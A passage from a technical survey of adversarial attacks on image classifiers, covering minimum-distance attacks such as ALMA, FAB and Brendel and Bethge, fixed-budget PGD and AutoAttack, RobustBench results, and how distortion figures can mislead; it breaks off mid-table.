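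$$\hat\mu = \begin{cases} \mu + 2\mu\rho h + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 h^2 & \text{if } h \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu}{(1-\rho h)^2} & \text{if } h < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\mu = \rho = 1$, an image at $h = 1$ gives a new weight of 3.5, and one at $h = -0.5$ gives 0.44. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, the weight stays the same. The run can therefore settle at the boundary with a weight that balances the penalty against the distance. In the two-pixel problem with squared L2 distance and the plain logit gap, that weight is 0.16, which the C&W search approaches over nine runs.

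Standard augmented Lagrangian methods minimise the objective almost fully before each update of the weight. That would be too slow here, so ALMA updates the image and the weight together. The weight then tends to spike, which drives the image too far from the original. ALMA smooths the weight by adding 90% of the old value to 10% of the new one, so the 3.5 above becomes 1.25. On one MNIST digit, smoothing reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. If ALMA finds no adversarial example and makes little progress for ten steps, it raises $\rho$ by 20%.

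For $h$, ALMA divides the logit margin by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits:

$$h = \frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

With logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class correct, $h$ is 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves $h$ at 0.5, so the larger logits of a distilled network wouldn't affect the penalty. The loss also has a targeted version.

Rony and colleagues tested ALMA with L1, L2 and two distances meant to match human perception. These were CIEDE2000, which measures colour difference, and LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. On CIFAR-10, ALMA reached a median L2 distance of 0.38, averaged over three networks, after 1,000 iterations. C&W reached 0.40 after about 78,000 passes through the network. On CROWN-IBP, an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ changes, ALMA succeeded on every digit, while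 C&W succeeded on only 3% despite its long search.

ALMA is weaker for L1. On ImageNet its median distance was 12.1 after 1,000 iterations, compared with 7.6 for FMN. The ALMA paper points out that FMN failed on about 6% of those images, but so few failures hardly affect a median and don't explain the gap. A C&W-style attack also beat ALMA for LPIPS on CIFAR-10, though it needed more than six times as many passes. ALMA follows the gradient of the distance, so it isn't suited to L0.

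### Two players and one objective

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the choice of weight as a game. One player changes the image to minimise

$$\lambda_1\|\delta\| + \lambda_2 \log\big(1 + e^{m}\big) \qquad \text{with } \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 1$$

where $m$ is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The other player sets the weights, raising $\lambda_2$ while the label is still correct and lowering it once the label is wrong. (The printed formula has this condition the wrong way round, but the text is clear.) Both players move at every iteration, so the attack needs no outer search.

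The loss is, up to a constant, the smooth logit margin that Carlini and Wagner tested as $f_7$. Its gradient never reaches zero, so it still moves the image slightly after the image has crossed the boundary. The second player then lowers the weight on this loss.

The basic version, PDGD, needs a gradient for the distance, so it converges slowly for L1 and can't handle L0. The second version, PDPGD, takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then applies a separate operation that reduces the distance. For L1 this operation is the shrinkage that EAD uses, and for L0 it resets every change below a threshold to zero.

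The L∞ operation avoids the alternation between pixels that led Carlini and Wagner to use a threshold schedule. For example, if three pixels have changes of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.10, and the total reduction is 0.10, the operation lowers the first two changes to 0.425 and leaves the third unchanged.

The published algorithms are for untargeted attacks, although the same approach would work for a chosen target with a different margin. Each run takes 500 iterations, but the best results needed many random starting points. For L2 on CIFAR-10, attacking 1,000 images took 1,157 seconds with 10 starts and 10,054 seconds with 100, compared with 15,230 seconds for C&W. Increasing the starts from 10 to 100 therefore used up most of the time saved over C&W, and it reduced the mean distance on the ordinary network only from 0.204 to 0.202.

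Extra starts mattered more for L1 attacks on a reduced version of ImageNet, where EAD was stronger than a single run of PDPGD but weaker than PDPGD with 10 starts. For L∞ attacks on the same images, ordinary projected gradient descent did slightly better on average than PDPGD, even when both had 10 starts.

### Following the boundary from the other side

A search that starts at the original image can fail if the gradients there are useless. The Brendel and Bethge attack avoids that region by starting from an image the network already misclassifies. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) used the nearest image in the dataset with a wrong label, or with the target label for a targeted attack. A binary search of up to ten steps along the line to the original image finds the boundary, which the attack then follows towards the original.

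In the two-pixel problem, an all-white starting image differs from the original by (0.7, 0.7). The line back to the original crosses the boundary at a change of about (0.286, 0.286), which is 0.404 from the original. The boundary point closest to the original, (0.24, 0.32), is only 0.057 further along the boundary.

On a real network, the attack solves a small optimisation problem for each move. It treats the boundary as flat and finds the point on it closest to the original image, while keeping the pixels valid and the move short. The boundary is where the logits of the correct class and its rival are equal, so the attack uses the same logit differences as C&W. It has versions for L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

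On a defensively distilled MNIST network, the attack hardly improved on C&W, with a median L2 distance for chosen targets of 2.05 against 2.09 for C&W. On the Madry MNIST network, which was trained to resist attack, the medians were 1.70 and 4.79. C&W had therefore come close to the best known distance on defensive distillation, the defence it was famous for breaking, but had missed much closer adversarial examples on the Madry network.

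The Brendel and Bethge attack needs a misclassified starting image, and its L0 and L1 versions are sensitive to their settings. On the Madry network, Pintor and colleagues measured a median of 8 changed pixels when they chose the best settings for each digit, but 152 when they used the same settings for all digits. FMN's median rose only from 9 to 33.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) works more like DeepFool. At each step it treats the boundaries with all the other classes as flat and projects the current image onto the nearest one, measured in L1, L2 or L∞ distance. Unlike DeepFool, it accounts for the pixel limits during the projection. It also biases its steps towards the original image to keep the distance small.

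FAB computes its steps from the differences between logits and the gradients of those differences, without a separate loss to minimise. Multiplying every logit by 100 therefore leaves the steps unchanged. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) cites this and the lack of a step size to choose as reasons to expect FAB to resist gradient masking.

The projection requires a gradient for every class. With ten classes, 100 iterations take 1,000 backward passes, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the standard version is impractical. A "targeted" version, which the attack collection AutoAttack includes, considers one class at a time to reduce computation. It still accepts any wrong label, so the attacker can't choose the label. FAB can also fail badly on robust networks. On one such network, Pintor and colleagues measured a median L1 distance of 109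 for FAB and 2.0 for FMN.

### What the later attacks kept from C&W

All of these attacks solve the minimum-distance problem that Carlini and Wagner took from Szegedy and colleagues, and most still use differences between logits.

| Attack | Distances | Loss | Chosen target | What replaces the search for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | L2 | cross-entropy | yes | a changing radius |
| FMN | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | logit margin | yes | a changing limit |
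| ALMA | L1, L2, perceptual distances | scaled logit margin | yes | a weight updated at each step |
| Primal-dual | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | smooth logit margin | not in the published algorithms | a weight updated at each step |
| Brendel and Bethge | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | logit difference | yes | moves along the boundary |
| FAB | L1, L2, L∞ | none, uses logit gaps | no | projection onto a flat boundary |

These attacks drop the tanh variable as well as the repeated runs. Instead, DDN, FMN, ALMA and the primal-dual attacks clip the pixels after each step. Clipping probably does little harm, even with the optimisers in ALMA and the primal-dual attacks. Carlini and Wagner warned against clipping with optimisers like these, but it made little difference in their own tests with the logit margin.

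Minimum-distance attacks remain in use. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined several of them and limited some to 100 to 200 passes through the network, because longer runs rarely found a closer adversarial example.

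## Fixed-budget attacks and AutoAttack

A minimum-distance attack looks for the nearest adversarial example, however far away it is. In a fixed-budget attack, the tester chooses a distance $\epsilon$ first, and the attack looks for any adversarial example within it. If $y$ is the correct label and $L$ a loss that grows as the network favours other labels, the attack tries to

$$\text{maximise } L(x+\delta,\ y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

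A fixed-budget attack succeeds on an image if it finds any change of size at most $\epsilon$ that makes the network assign a wrong label. The network's robust accuracy is the share of images that it still classifies correctly under the attack. In the two-pixel problem from the earlier sections, the smallest L∞ change that works is 2/7, or about 0.286, so an attack can succeed with a budget of 0.3 but not with 0.28.

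Any real attack may miss some adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks.

### Why adversarial training favoured a fixed budget

The fixed budget became standard largely through adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as

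$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

The inner problem is a fixed-budget attack on the current network. The outer problem adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to improve the network on the images the attack has just found. Fixing the set of allowed changes also gives training a clear goal, since no allowed attack can succeed if the loss is small for every change in the set. In practice the attack finds only some of the bad changes, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness.

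Computing time mattered too, because training goes through the images many times and has to attack each of them every time. Mądry and colleagues used 7 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10, whereas Carlini's code for the L2 attack takes up to 90,000. A single step would be faster still, but at large $\epsilon$ the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that the fast gradient sign method produces and had no robustness against a multi-step attack.

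The budget has to be small enough that an image's correct label doesn't change. Mądry and colleagues point out that an L∞ budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. They were discussing an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.7$. A network must give identical images the same label, so the attack in that paper must have missed many adversarial examples.

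### Projected gradient descent

The attack that Mądry and colleagues used for both training and testing is projected gradient descent (PGD). It is the iterated gradient sign method of Kurakin and colleagues with a random starting point:

1. Pick a random image within $\epsilon$ of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, normally cross-entropy, at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
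4. Project the result back into the allowed set. For L∞, this means clipping each change to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and each pixel to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of iterations, then start again from another random image if the tester wants restarts.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\ x^k,\ y))\big)$$

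where $\Pi$ is the projection. For L2, the attack usually steps along the normalised gradient instead of its sign and shortens any change longer than $\epsilon$.

In the two-pixel problem, suppose $\epsilon = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the random start is $\delta = (-0.1,\ 0.2)$. Both pixels should rise, so the attack moves $\delta$ to (0, 0.3), (0.1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.3) and then (0.3, 0.3). There the target class leads by $3 \times 0.3 + 4 \times 0.3 - 2 = 0.1$, so the attack succeeds. With $\epsilon = 0.28$, it would end at (0.28, 0.28), where the target class still trails by 0.04.

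On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.3$ and 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel's allowed range can be up to 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one end can't reach the other in 40 steps. This may partly explain why using 100 steps lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. Adding 20 restarts lowered it to 89.3%.

Madry et al. also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, although the attack had ended at many different points. From this they conjectured that no attack based on the loss gradient would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network, but it failed badly for some other defences.

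### The margin loss inside PGD

PGD works with any loss that has a useful gradient. Mądry and colleagues also ran it with Carlini and Wagner's untargeted margin, $\max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_y$. This attack uses the C&W loss without the tanh variable, the trade-off constant $c$ or the attempt to minimise distance. They called it "CW" in their results, and many later papers do the same, so a "CW" column in a table of robust accuracies often refers to this attack rather than one of the original three.

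| Network | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.8% | 93.2% (40 steps) | 94.0% (40 steps) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% (20 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

Cross-entropy was slightly stronger on both networks, even though it used fewer steps on CIFAR-10. Raising the confidence $\kappa$ to 50 on MNIST made almost no difference (93.9%).

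This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's comparison, in which cross-entropy found much more distant examples than the margin, because the two faults cross-entropy had there matter less here. The first was that it kept pushing images further away after the label had changed, which the budget now prevents. The second was a vanishing gradient on confidently classified images. Adversarially trained networks suffer less from this because robust models tend to be underconfident, as Croce and colleagues found.

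*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) made a much larger comparison, over 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, and the margin loss gave the stronger attack on average. The best version of ordinary PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss. The paper's improved version of PGD left 54.0% and 49.5%. Three networks account for about three quarters of the gap between these last two averages. On one of them, robust accuracy was 85.6% with cross-entropy and close to zero with the margin loss. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, however, cross-entropy was about one point stronger.

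The choice of loss rarely matters much, but attacks that use cross-entropy can sometimes greatly overestimate robustness. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average, though it sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching between the two losses within one run lowered robust accuracy by about one more percentage point.

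### Targeted runs as a search aid

Carlini and Wagner ran targeted attacks because the attacker's goal was to force a chosen label. In fixed-budget tests, any wrong label usually counts as a success, but many of the strongest attacks are still targeted. They aim at one wrong class after another because this finds adversarial examples that an untargeted search misses.

The untargeted margin follows whichever wrong class is ahead at the current image, which may be a class that never wins within the budget. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a single input value and three classes. Suppose the value may change by up to 0.1, and the two wrong classes have these logits relative to the correct one:

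$$A:\ -1 + 8\delta \qquad\qquad B:\ -1 - 12\delta$$

Class A reaches at most −0.2, at $\delta = 0.1$. Class B reaches +0.2 at $\delta = -0.1$, so an adversarial example exists. If PGD starts at a positive $\delta$, A scores higher than B, so the attack moves to $\delta = 0.1$ and fails. It succeeds only from a negative start, so two random starts find the example with probability 75%. One run targeting A and one targeting B always find it.

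Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack runs once for each wrong class, or only for the most likely few. Each run maximises $Z_t - Z_y$, the logit of one target class $t$ minus that of the correct class $y$, and any wrong label counts as a success. They proved that on a linear classifier with a convex set of allowed changes, one run per wrong class always finds the best attack. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts found 96.2% of the adversarial examples that existed, but only 92.4% when just one wrong class was within reach. This is a little worrying, because good defences presumably leave few classes within reach.

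Adversarial training makes many networks nearly linear close to the data. The next table gives robust accuracy after both attacks had each taken 180,000 gradient steps per CIFAR-10 image and 1.8 million per MNIST digit. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Network | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, from Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
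| MNIST, from Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The gains from using many targets on CIFAR-10 are small, but extra restarts of ordinary PGD had stopped helping there. On MNIST, many different starting points are more useful than many targets because the network is far from linear. Gowal and colleagues found this nonlinearity by measuring how much the gradients vary around each digit.

Targeted runs can also change how two defences compare. On ImageNet with $\epsilon = 16/255$, a network with "denoising" layers looked more robust than the standard version under ordinary PGD, but about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Sparse attacks may behave differently, since Zhong and Liu found that targeted runs were weaker there for the same amount of computation.

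### Step sizes that adjust themselves

PGD's result depends on its step size, and no single size works best on every network. On one CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with steps of $\epsilon/10$ left 17% of images correctly classified, while steps of $2\epsilon$ left 4%. On another, the smaller steps were more effective, leaving 44% correctly classified compared with 49% for the larger steps. A researcher who tries only one size may therefore overestimate a network's robustness.

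Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, which can carry a pixel across its whole range, and reduces it when progress stalls. In a run of 100 iterations it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step if either of these is true:

- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last check.
- The attack kept the same step size at the last check, and the highest loss so far hasn't improved since then.

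After halving the step, APGD goes back to the image with the highest loss so far. The large early steps explore the allowed set, and the small late ones refine the best image. The schedule scales with the number of iterations, so a longer run also explores for longer. Each update combines 75% new step with 25% momentum from the previous update.

APGD beat all six versions of fixed-step PGD on 32 of the 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which PGD did best with the extreme step size of $2\epsilon$. Steps that large turn PGD into something like a random search, which still works when the gradients are misleading.

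### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein also wanted a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another difference between logits:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

Here $Z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit, $Z_{(3)}$ the third largest, and so on. The ALMA attack uses the same ratio with the opposite sign. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong. The targeted form for a class $t$ is

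$$\text{targeted DLR} = -\frac{Z_y - Z_t}{Z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Z_{(3)} + Z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may have the third-largest logit. With the original denominator, the loss would then be −1 for every such image, so its gradient would be zero. The new denominator requires at least four classes.

Suppose the logits are (10, 7, 4, 1) and the first class is correct. The margin is 7 − 10 = −3. Untargeted DLR is −3/(10 − 4) = −0.5. With the third class as the target, the numerator is 10 − 4 = 6 and the denominator 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, so targeted DLR is −0.8. Now multiply all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does:

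| Quantity | Logits (10, 7, 4, 1) | Logits (1000, 700, 400, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −3 | −300 |
| Untargeted DLR | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DLR targeted at the third class | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Slope of cross-entropy in the correct logit | −0.05 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |

The cross-entropy slope is minus the total probability of the wrong classes. After the multiplication, the most likely wrong class has a probability of $e^{-300}$, or about $10^{-130}$, which rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't move. A tiny nonzero slope would still work, because the L∞ attack uses only its sign.

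Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence on which PGD with cross-entropy hardly worked, because almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

Multiplying the logits by 100 also makes the plain margin's gradient 100 times larger but leaves its signs unchanged. Scale therefore can't explain why DLR beat the margin by as much as 21 percentage points on some networks, while the margin never beat DLR by more than 5. DLR's denominator also changes the search direction. At logits of (10, 7, 4, 1), the margin gives equal weight to lowering the correct class's logit and raising its closest rival's. DLR gives twice as much weight to raising the rival as to lowering the correct class, and it also favours lowering the third class. This probably keeps the search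 on one rival for longer, though Croce and Hein didn't test that explanation separately.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy:** one untargeted run of 100 iterations.
- **APGD with targeted DLR:** 100 iterations towards each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
- **Targeted FAB:** 100 iterations towards each of the same nine classes. FAB minimises distance, so its result counts only if it lies within $\epsilon$.
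- **Square Attack:** a random search with up to 5,000 queries. It changes square patches of the image and uses only the network's outputs, never its gradients.

AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The targeted attacks use nine target classes, which cover every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 9 of the 999 on ImageNet.

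Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted attacks before choosing between them. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version of APGD with DLR was stronger on 35 of 36 networks, and targeted FAB was stronger on 29 of 32. The largest gap was on a CIFAR-10 defence whose robust accuracy was 48.4% under untargeted APGD and 35.9% under the targeted version. The targeted attacks had nine runs and the untargeted ones five, so part of the advantage may come from extra computation. However, Gowal and colleagues gave both kinds of attack equal computation and also found targeted attacks stronger, except on MNIST, where both studies found untargeted attacks stronger.

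AutoAttack uses far less computation than competing attacks. Gowal and colleagues' strongest attack alternated MultiTargeted with the ordinary margin and took 200,000 gradient steps per image to reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%. AutoAttack reached 44.04% on what appears to be the same network, with at most 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries.

### Re-evaluating published defences

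Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 networks without a random component, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining network, they measured robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original paper, which had used an attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

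The table shows six of the CIFAR-10 defences, with L∞ budgets of about 8/255. The figures are percentages of images still classified correctly.

| Defence | No attack | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.7 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 59.5 |
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
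| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.3 | 68.7 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Modified softmax loss, no adversarial training | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary adversarial training lost only about three points. Several newer methods reported as improvements on it turned out to be much less robust than the 2017 network.

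No attack in AutoAttack is the best on every network. On their worst networks, APGD with cross-entropy was 89 percentage points behind the best single attack, Square Attack was 70 behind and FAB was 59 behind. APGD with targeted DLR was never more than 12 behind. The k-winners-take-all defence shows why AutoAttack includes a black-box attack, Square Attack. The defence makes the network's output discontinuous, so gradients are a poor guide. FAB found no adversarial examples, although its designers hoped it would resist gradient masking. Square Attack did best, and with twice the queries and ten restarts it lowered robust accuracy to 8%, so AutoAttack's figure of 18.5% was too high.

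Square Attack also gave the lowest robust accuracy on all nine MNIST networks, tying with targeted DLR on one. It's odd that a random search beats three gradient attacks on networks trained against gradient attacks. The result suggests that these networks' gradients are less informative than Mądry and colleagues had assumed.

Croce and Hein also tested six networks with a random component, three of them at two budgets, for nine tests in all. For the other three networks, they averaged 20 gradients at each step of APGD and left out FAB. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy in all nine tests, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, but not as a replacement for attacks designed against a particular defence.

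### RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues set these budgets:

| Dataset | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | – |

Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed an average perturbation of 0.013 to reach a random target on their undefended CIFAR-10 network. The budget of 8/255, or 0.031, is more than twice that, and an ordinary network attacked within it has 0% accuracy.

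To enter the ranking, a model must generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time and not run an optimisation loop while it classifies. Models that break these rules often resist standard attacks without being more robust, and testing them properly requires attacks designed for each one. The rules make the ranking more reliable, but they exclude some defences that might work.

If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, RobustBench reports that result too. For the top model of 2021, adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%, a difference of two images in 10,000.

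The best L∞ entries on CIFAR-10 have improved more slowly in recent years. The first two rows come from the RobustBench leaderboard in late 2020, and the third comes from the paper by Croce and colleagues. The last comes from *Initial Query*, a page on Carlini's website with a copy of the leaderboard from 2024 or later.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
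| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry in 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best entry in the later copy, published 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |

Models added since that copy may have done better. The 2023 model was trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, and the second-placed model, at 70.69%, used the same number. The best of these networks still misclassifies another 22% of the test images when an attacker may change each value by up to eight intensity levels.

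RobustBench's designers said they would switch to another attack if it consistently beat AutoAttack with similar compute and no tuning. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed combinations of minimum-distance attacks instead. On a measure that covers a range of budgets, these matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences for L2 and on up to 10 of 13 for L∞. RobustBench still ranked models with AutoAttack then, although the ranking can change at other values of $\epsilon$.

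The leaderboard also does not show how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images, because it includes no comparable ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds them and finds that recent robust models have come closer to the accuracy of ordinary ones, but the gap remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

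## What distortion figures show and how attacks are compared

RobustBench reports robust accuracy at one value of $\epsilon$, whereas Carlini and Wagner reported mean distances. Both kinds of figure are easy to misread, because two papers can report different numbers for the same change to the same image, and an attack's mean distance can be lower because it fails on the difficult images.

### Units and image size

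An L0 distance of 30 on CIFAR-10 could mean from 10 to 30 altered pixels if it counts each colour channel separately. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they evaluated JSMA both ways, but their results table gives one figure per attack, with no note on which count it uses.

The other three distances depend on the pixel scale. Compared with a scale of 0 to 1, they are twice as large on a scale of −1 to 1 and 255 times as large on a scale of 0 to 255. The C&W L2 attack's mean distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10, measured on the 0 to 1 scale, becomes 84 on the 0 to 255 scale.

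Papers have calculated "L2 distortion" in different ways. Szegedy and colleagues divided the sum of squared pixel changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root, while DeepFool divided the L2 distance by the image's L2 norm. Szegedy and colleagues' figure of about 0.06 on MNIST corresponds to an ordinary L2 distance of 0.06 × 28, or about 1.7. That is almost the same as the C&W attack's 1.76, but someone comparing the printed figures might think the older attack's distortion was nearly 30 times smaller.

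Image size matters too. Suppose every value in an image changes by one intensity level, or 1/255:

| Distance | MNIST, 784 values | CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | ImageNet for Inception v3, 268,203 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| L2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 2.03 |
| L1 | 3.1 | 12 | 1,052 |

An L2 distance of 2 amounts to a change of about one level per pixel value in an ImageNet picture but 18 in an MNIST digit.

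Images that the network already misclassifies can also lower the average. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the best-case attack needs no change for 20% of the images. Their own CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, and they seem to have filtered out misclassified images only for ImageNet. If a fifth of the CIFAR-10 distances were zero, the best-case L2 mean would be about 0.21 for the correctly classified images, instead of 0.17 for all images.

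### Averages that leave out failures

When an attack fails, it has no distance to report, so most papers average over the successes. The comparison of losses by Carlini and Wagner shows how misleading this can be. The table gives their results for the hardest target class of each MNIST digit:

| Treatment of pixel limits | Margin on probabilities: success | Mean L2 | Margin on logits: success | Mean L2 |
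|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh variable | 18% | 2.93 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Clipping inside f | 40% | 10.22 | 100% | 7.50 |
| Projection | 53% | 18.90 | 100% | 5.89 |

In the first row, the margin on probabilities has a mean distance of 2.93, less than half the 6.03 for the margin on logits, but it failed on 82% of the digits. Its mean leaves out those failures, so it may not have found a closer example on any digit. The margin on logits could reach its mean of 6.03 by averaging the same 2.93 on the digits where both succeeded and 6.71 on the rest.

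The margin on probabilities also seems to get worse as it succeeds more often, with its mean distortion rising from 2.93 to 18.90 as its success rate rises from 18% to 53%. The extra successes must include some very large changes, since turning a fully black digit image white gives an L2 distance of only 28.

One remedy is to count every failure as an infinite distance and report the median. All three medians for the margin on logits would then be finite, while an attack that failed on 82% of the digits would have an infinite median.

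### Does stopping the L2 attack stop the others?

Carlini and Wagner concluded their 2017 paper by advising designers of defences to establish robustness under L2 distance, because a defence that prevents their L2 attack "will prevent our other attacks".

If the L2 attack finds no adversarial example at any distance, the L0 attack finds none either, because it runs the L2 attack in every round. The L∞ attack uses the same label loss and would probably struggle as well. But an attack without a distance limit usually finds something in the end. People normally say that a defence "stops" an attack when it holds up within some budget, and robustness within an L2 budget need not carry over to other distance measures.

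For a change $\delta$ to an image with $n$ values, the distances satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55.4. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows an L2 change of up to 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The next table gives the largest distance of each kind that the usual budgets allow:

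| Budget on CIFAR-10 | Largest L1 | Largest L2 | Largest L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 8/255 | 96 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| L2 of 0.5 | 28 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1 of 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |

Each budget allows changes that both of the others forbid. Robustness to every L2 change up to 0.5 guarantees robustness to L∞ changes only up to 0.009, or about two levels. That L2 robustness doesn't cover every change to a single pixel either, because turning one black pixel white in all three channels gives an L2 distance of 1.73.

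These are worst cases, and a real network might still resist changes outside the budget it was trained for. Scionis and colleagues measured how often this happens by attacking the same CIFAR-10 networks under several distances. The figures below are percentages of 1,000 images that each network still classified correctly under their strongest combination of attacks:

| Network trained to resist | L1 of 12 | L2 of 0.5 | L∞ of 8/255 |
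|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ changes | 7.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| L2 changes | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| L1 changes | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ changes | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| L0 changes | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

The networks trained for L∞ and for L1 have almost the same robust accuracy under L2, at 62.7% and 62.2%. They differ by 44 percentage points under L1 and by 31 points, in the other direction, under L∞, so the L1 budget of 12 is not just a harsher test than the L2 budget of 0.5. Someone who tested only L2 would have considered the two networks equally robust, so the 2017 advice does not hold for budgets like these.

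Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, tested a related question on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. Mądry's group had invited others to attack the network within that limit. Sharma and Chen dropped the limit. They generated adversarial examples on three undefended networks with EAD, the attack that adds an L1 penalty to the C&W loss, and then tried these examples on the defended network. They used 1,000 digits and a random target for each:

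| Attack | Success on the defended network | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ |
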